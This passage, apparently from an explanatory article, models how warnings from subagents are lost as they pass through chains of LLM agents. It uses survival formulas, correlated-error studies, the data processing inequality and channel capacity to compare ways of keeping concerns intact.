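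This does not show that MAST overlooks many ways of losing information, because MAST makes finer distinctions than the newer taxonomy about how agents coordinate. Developers' reports are also unlikely to reveal much about lost warnings, since developers mostly report faults they can see, such as a crash or a wrong result. If an orchestrator drops the warning about the backup and writes a tidy status line, the developer has nothing to report until someone tries to restore the order records.

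## How the odds of survival fall with each added relay

Counts of failures in recorded runs can't give the chance that a particular warning gets through a chain, because nobody knows how many warnings there were to lose. A simple model at least shows how that chance depends on the number of relays. Assume that each relay keeps a concern with probability s, whatever happened earlier in the chain, and that no relay can bring back a concern that has disappeared. The survival probability after n relays is then:

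S(n) = sⁿ

| Chance that one relay keeps the concern (s) | After 1 relay | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

In Claude Code, a finding from the lowest level of subagents passes through five relays before it reaches a person. Even if each relay passes on nine warnings out of ten, only 59% reach the person.

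The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of loss. In the 0.9 row, they are 9 to 1 in favour after one relay, 2.7 to 1 after three and 1.4 to 1 after five. After ten relays, they are nearly 2 to 1 against.

Setting sʰ = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives the half-life h:

h = ln 2 / (−ln s)

The half-life, or the number of relays after which half the concerns remain, is 69 if each relay keeps 99% of concerns, 6.6 if it keeps 90%, 1.9 if it keeps 70% and 1 if it keeps 50%. Raising the share kept from 90% to 99% therefore makes the half-life about ten times longer, while raising it from 50% to 70% only about doubles it.

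When relays differ in how reliably they pass concerns on, the share that survives the whole chain is the product of their individual rates. Four relays at 0.99 and one at 0.5 let 48% of concerns through. Making the four good relays perfect would raise that only to 50%, but raising the bad one to 0.9 would bring it to 86%.

### Why real curves level off

Ghafouri and Ferrara sent the library article through 100 hops. About a third of its elements remained after 20 hops, and about a third still remained after 100. This does not fit the formula, because a constant rate of loss that left 34% after 20 hops would have left less than 1% after 100.

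A likely reason is that some elements are much sturdier than others. Take a chain in which half of all concerns always survive and the other half survive each hop with probability 0.8. The average rate at the first hop is 0.9, but the curve soon parts from the one that a constant 0.9 would give:

| Relays | Half always survive, half survive at 0.8 | All survive at 0.9 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
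| 5 | 66% | 59% |
| 10 | 55% | 35% |
| 20 | 51% | 12% |

The fragile concerns disappear first, so later relays mostly handle sturdy ones and lose fewer of them, without having become any more careful. The general formula is:

S(n) = f + (1 − f)rⁿ

Here f is the share of concerns that always survive, and r is the chance that each of the others survives a hop. The curve levels off at f instead of falling to zero.

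Converting the result of a long telephone-game experiment into a single per-hop rate causes the opposite mistake: it can make a short chain look safer than it is. In the mixed chain, 51% of concerns survived 20 hops, which works out at about 97% per hop. At that rate, 90% would survive three hops, but the true figure is 76%.

The average also doesn't describe any individual concern. After 20 hops, all of the sturdy concerns survive, and about 1% of the fragile ones do. The person in charge may come to trust the chain if reports of failed restores always get through, even though the chain nearly always drops a remark about a log that stops early.

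### A concern in several parts

Survival is harder when the reader needs the claim, the doubt and the source together. If a relay keeps the claim with probability 0.95, the doubt with 0.8 and the source with 0.9, and loses each independently of the others, then:

chance that all three survive = (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9)ⁿ = 0.684ⁿ

After five relays, the claim survives in 77% of chains, the source in 59% and the doubt in 33%. All three survive in 15%. If the message also includes a request with a 90% chance of surviving each relay, all four survive in 9% of chains.

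Relays probably don't lose the parts of a concern independently, because a relay can cut or copy a whole sentence, along with every part in it. The concern is therefore more likely to arrive whole than if its parts were lost separately, but the chance is never above 33%, which is the chance that its most fragile part, the doubt, survives.

The chance that a concern has any effect also depends on the agents at the two ends. If w is the chance that the finder reports the concern and u is the chance that the final reader acts on it, the overall chance is w × S(n) × u. When w and u are both 0.8, this is 38% with five relays that each have a 0.9 chance of passing the concern on, and only 64% even with perfect relays.

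### Rates from the experiments

No experiment has measured s for a planted warning, so the per-hop rates below are rough calculations from published figures, not the researchers' own estimates.

In Zeng's weak relay, 94% of the facts that were correct after the first hop were still correct after the sixth when the format was JSON. That is a survival rate of 0.94^(1/5), or about 0.99, per hop. The other four formats kept 74% to 85%, or 0.94 to 0.97 per hop. Small differences in these rates compound, and they correspond to a half-life of about 56 hops for JSON and 12 to 21 for the others.

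They also leave out the first hop, at which the weak relay had to turn a paragraph into JSON and only 80% of the facts came through. If s₁ is the rate at the first hop and r the rate afterwards, then:

S(n) = s₁ × rⁿ⁻¹

The calculated chance of survival across five relays using JSON is 76%. Applying the later relays' rate to every relay would give 94%, so a developer who measured only the middle of the chain would miss most of the loss.

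Hedges do much worse in free retelling. In the library article their half-life was one hop, so no more than about half survived the first relay, which puts s at about 0.5. If s stayed at 0.5, 3% would survive five relays. The true figure is probably higher, because a hedge that survives one rewrite may be more likely than average to survive the next. The estimate is also based on only two phrases.

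For newer models, the best available figure comes from Liu's chains of 300-character notes, where 87% to 89% of the facts that were correct in one note were still correct in the next. If that rate held, 50% to 56% would survive five handoffs. Liu's agents were also adding new discoveries, as an orchestrator often does, so this figure may reflect ordinary work better than Zeng's. But it covers facts about an artificial world, and doubts could be more or less likely to survive than those facts.

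### Two routes to the same reader

A developer could send the subagent's report to the person by two separate chains. If each chain has n relays and they fail independently, both lose the concern with probability (1 − sⁿ)², so at least one delivers it with probability:

1 − (1 − sⁿ)²

With five relays at 0.9 on each route, a second route raises survival from 59% to 83%. With relays at 0.7, it raises survival from 17% to 31%, slightly less than the 34% from removing two relays and keeping a single chain.

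The formula counts a concern as delivered if either report contains it, so when only one does, the reader has to take the warning seriously. Majority voting would be a bad way to settle the difference. With three routes of five relays at 0.7, at least one route delivers the warning 42% of the time, but two or more do so only 8% of the time, which is worse than a single route. Accepting a warning from any route avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

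Routes that use copies of one model are also unlikely to fail independently. The copies have the same training and usually the same instructions, so they will often treat the same details as unimportant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models' mistakes on exam-style questions and finds that two models often agree when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and two related versions of Meta's Llama 3 gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so switching to better models would not remove the problem.

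Relays that use different models may still make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These figures can't be applied directly to relays that leave out a warning, because that is a different kind of error from choosing a wrong option.

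Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model of shared failure that works for relays too. With probability ρ, one outcome applies to every copy, and otherwise each copy succeeds or fails by itself. If a single route delivers the concern with probability p, two routes deliver it with probability:

1 − [ρ(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)(1 − p)²]

For p = 0.59 and ρ = 0.5, the warning survives on at least one of the two routes 71% of the time, instead of 83% if failures were independent. Adding more routes could raise this to at most 80%, because the shared failures remain. If another agent merges the two reports and keeps the warning 80% of the time, the person sees it 57% of the time, slightly less than the 59% with one route and no merging.

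Anchan and Sen point out that how much extra copies help depends on more than ρ, because failures can be shared in other ways. In the mixed chain, for example, half the concerns are sturdy and half are fragile. For two such routes of 20 relays each, the independent formula gives a 76% chance of survival, but the actual chance is 51%, because a second route adds nothing for concerns that always survive and almost nothing for those that rarely do. This gap exists even if the relays' random choices are independent.

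Two routes that begin with the same subagent both lack whatever it failed to report. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) simulated a system in which two branches draw on one source and then merge. When the source failed, quality at the merge dropped by 29%. But sharing the source lowered average quality by less than 1%, so an average over ordinary runs would hardly reveal the weakness.

### What the data processing inequality rules out

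The formulas so far assume that a relay can't restore a lost concern. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, gives the reason. Let Y be the truth, such as whether the backup is complete, C the evidence and M a message written from C alone. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

*Mutual information*, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. No message in a chain can therefore reveal more about the backup than the message before it.

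In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026), Tran and Kiela used the inequality to argue that one agent with the whole context should do at least as well as several agents that exchange messages. ("Multi-hop" questions take several steps of reasoning.) Their proof is that an agent with the full context could write the message itself, then apply whatever rule the message's reader would have applied. It would make the same decisions, so the best rule for the full context can't be worse than the best rule for the message.

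They tested this with three families of models, giving single agents and groups the same allowance of reasoning text. The single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it at every allowance except the smallest. With 500 tokens of reasoning, the gap was small. Single agents averaged 39.0% across models and question sets, and sequences of agents averaged 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the smallest allowance, single agents averaged 29.0% and sequences 36.4%. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares ideal readers and a model with 100 tokens hardly reasons at all.

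Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) makes the same distinction in *PACE*: a real model may gain from the extra computation of a discussion, even if it learns nothing new. In practice, using that computation in other ways has often helped more. Across nine published studies, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget.

Like the bound that Ao and colleagues proved, the inequality doesn't specify how fast information is lost, so it is compatible with any s from 0 to 1. It also applies to information rather than wording. If an orchestrator adds "check the backup first" to every report regardless of its contents, a text search will find a warning even after the original one was lost, but a reader can't learn anything about this particular backup from it.

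### Opening the log again

The theorem covers only messages written from earlier messages, so an agent that reopens the backup log can recover what the chain lost. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) proves that when agents debate, information about the evidence can't grow while they only transform each other's text, but it can when they return to the evidence. In one of the paper's debate set-ups, agents kept 88% of the accuracy they had without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported their reasoning fell by 43%. A method that made agents question the evidence directly brought that score back to 98% of what it was without debate.

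In the October 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues separated the effect of access to the source from the effect of extra thought. A planner that assigned appointments using specialists' short reports got five of eight cases right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer who could open the original records read an average of 2.25 more records per case and got all eight right. The sample is small, but Ao and colleagues also calculated that the planner's decisions were already the best that the reports allowed, so more thought could not have helped.

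They also show that a report can be useful without containing the answer. One specialist might report a single yes or no on whether a particular provider is free, and another on whether any provider is free. A "yes" from the second doesn't name anyone, but it shows the planner which record to open. Similarly, a relay that shortens the backup warning to "see the last line of the backup log" keeps what a reader needs to find the rest.

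The survival formula changes if relays sometimes check the source. Let g be the chance that a relay which receives no warning finds the problem for itself. Then:

S(n + 1) = s × S(n) + g × (1 − S(n))

For s = 0.9 and g = 0.1, survival is 66% after five relays and 55% after ten, and it settles at 50%. The chain with half sturdy and half fragile concerns gives the same figures, so we can't tell from the shape of a curve why it levels off. In the mixed chain, half of the concerns are almost certain to disappear, whereas every concern has the same chance of surviving in the chain that checks the source. Raising g to 0.3 in that chain would lift the plateau to 75%. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents never saw the original article again, so a mixture of sturdy and fragile details is the better explanation for their plateau.

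Azevedo uses a similar recursion for chains with a reviewer after each agent. In a simplified version, an agent with good input is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so the first stage's output is right 97% of the time. Multiplying five 97% rates together gives 86% for a five-stage chain, but the recursion gives 96% because each reviewer can also repair errors from earlier stages. A reviewer who sees only "backup reviewed" cannot repair those errors.

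### When one agent has too much to read

The other reply to Tran and Kiela is that their theorem assumes the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, but real models overlook things in long contexts. If the agent effectively works from a damaged version of its context, the inequality no longer shows that the damaged version is better than a well-written message. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this limitation, and when they deliberately corrupted the context heavily enough, the groups of agents did better than the single agent.

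Anchan and Sen calculate when a chain of fresh agents is more likely to succeed than a single agent whose context keeps growing. In their illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails at about 1% of steps, but the failure rate of an agent that carries the whole history reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. If each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%, using a new agent for every transaction beats using a single agent on ledgers of 22 transactions or more. If each handoff lowers it by about 5%, the break-even point rises to 52 transactions. With the 2% loss, changing agents every four or five transactions works best because it requires fewer handoffs.

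They then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that a chain would do better from about 10 transactions on. It did better at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100), and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. The result may not carry over to warnings. An agent handing over a ledger knows the next one will need the balance, whereas a subagent often can't tell which oddity in a log will matter. Still, an orchestrator that read all fifty logs itself could also miss the one that stops early.

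### The weakest link

Information theory also has a more hopeful result. The *capacity* of a noisy link is the most information it can carry per use while keeping errors as rare as anyone likes. Azevedo treats each agent as a link that passes on a yes or no and gets it wrong with probability ε. Its capacity in bits is:

capacity = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.1, a relay's capacity is 0.53 bits. Azevedo proves that a chain's capacity can't exceed that of its weakest link, and states that suitable coding can make the two equal. If so, five relays in a row, each with a 10% error rate, could carry as much information as one.

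Coding slows the fall in survival probability by adding redundancy, which lets each relay correct errors before it passes the message on. Without coding, a yes or no that goes through five relays, each with a 10% chance of flipping it, arrives wrong 34% of the time. If every relay sends three copies and the next one takes the majority, the answer arrives wrong 13% of the time. With nine copies, the error rate is 0.4%. Better codes need less repetition, but they work on long blocks of messages at once.

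Azevedo's condition for equality is too weak, because it requires coding only across the whole chain, from the first sender to the last reader. If the relays in between just pass on what they receive, two links with a 10% error rate act as one link with an 18% error rate, and capacity falls from 0.53 bits for a single link to 0.32 bits for the pair. The chain can reach the capacity of its weakest link only if each relay decodes the message, corrects it and encodes it again.

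The relays also need to handle long blocks. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), a survey of signalling by molecules, reports that when relays can process only blocks of a fixed size, the chain's capacity falls exponentially with its length, towards the amount it could carry with no possibility of error. For links that always have some chance of turning a yes into a no, that amount is zero.

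An agent that relays one report at a time is much closer to this limited relay than to the ideal one. A warning is a single short message, so there is no long block to protect. Repeating it three times would probably not help much, since summarisers tend to remove repetition and an agent that drops one copy as unimportant will drop the others too. Quoting the log line beside the claim adds more useful redundancy, since a relay that garbles one may leave the other intact. Software can do better by attaching the subagent's exact words to every later summary, so no relay has to decide whether to repeat the warning.
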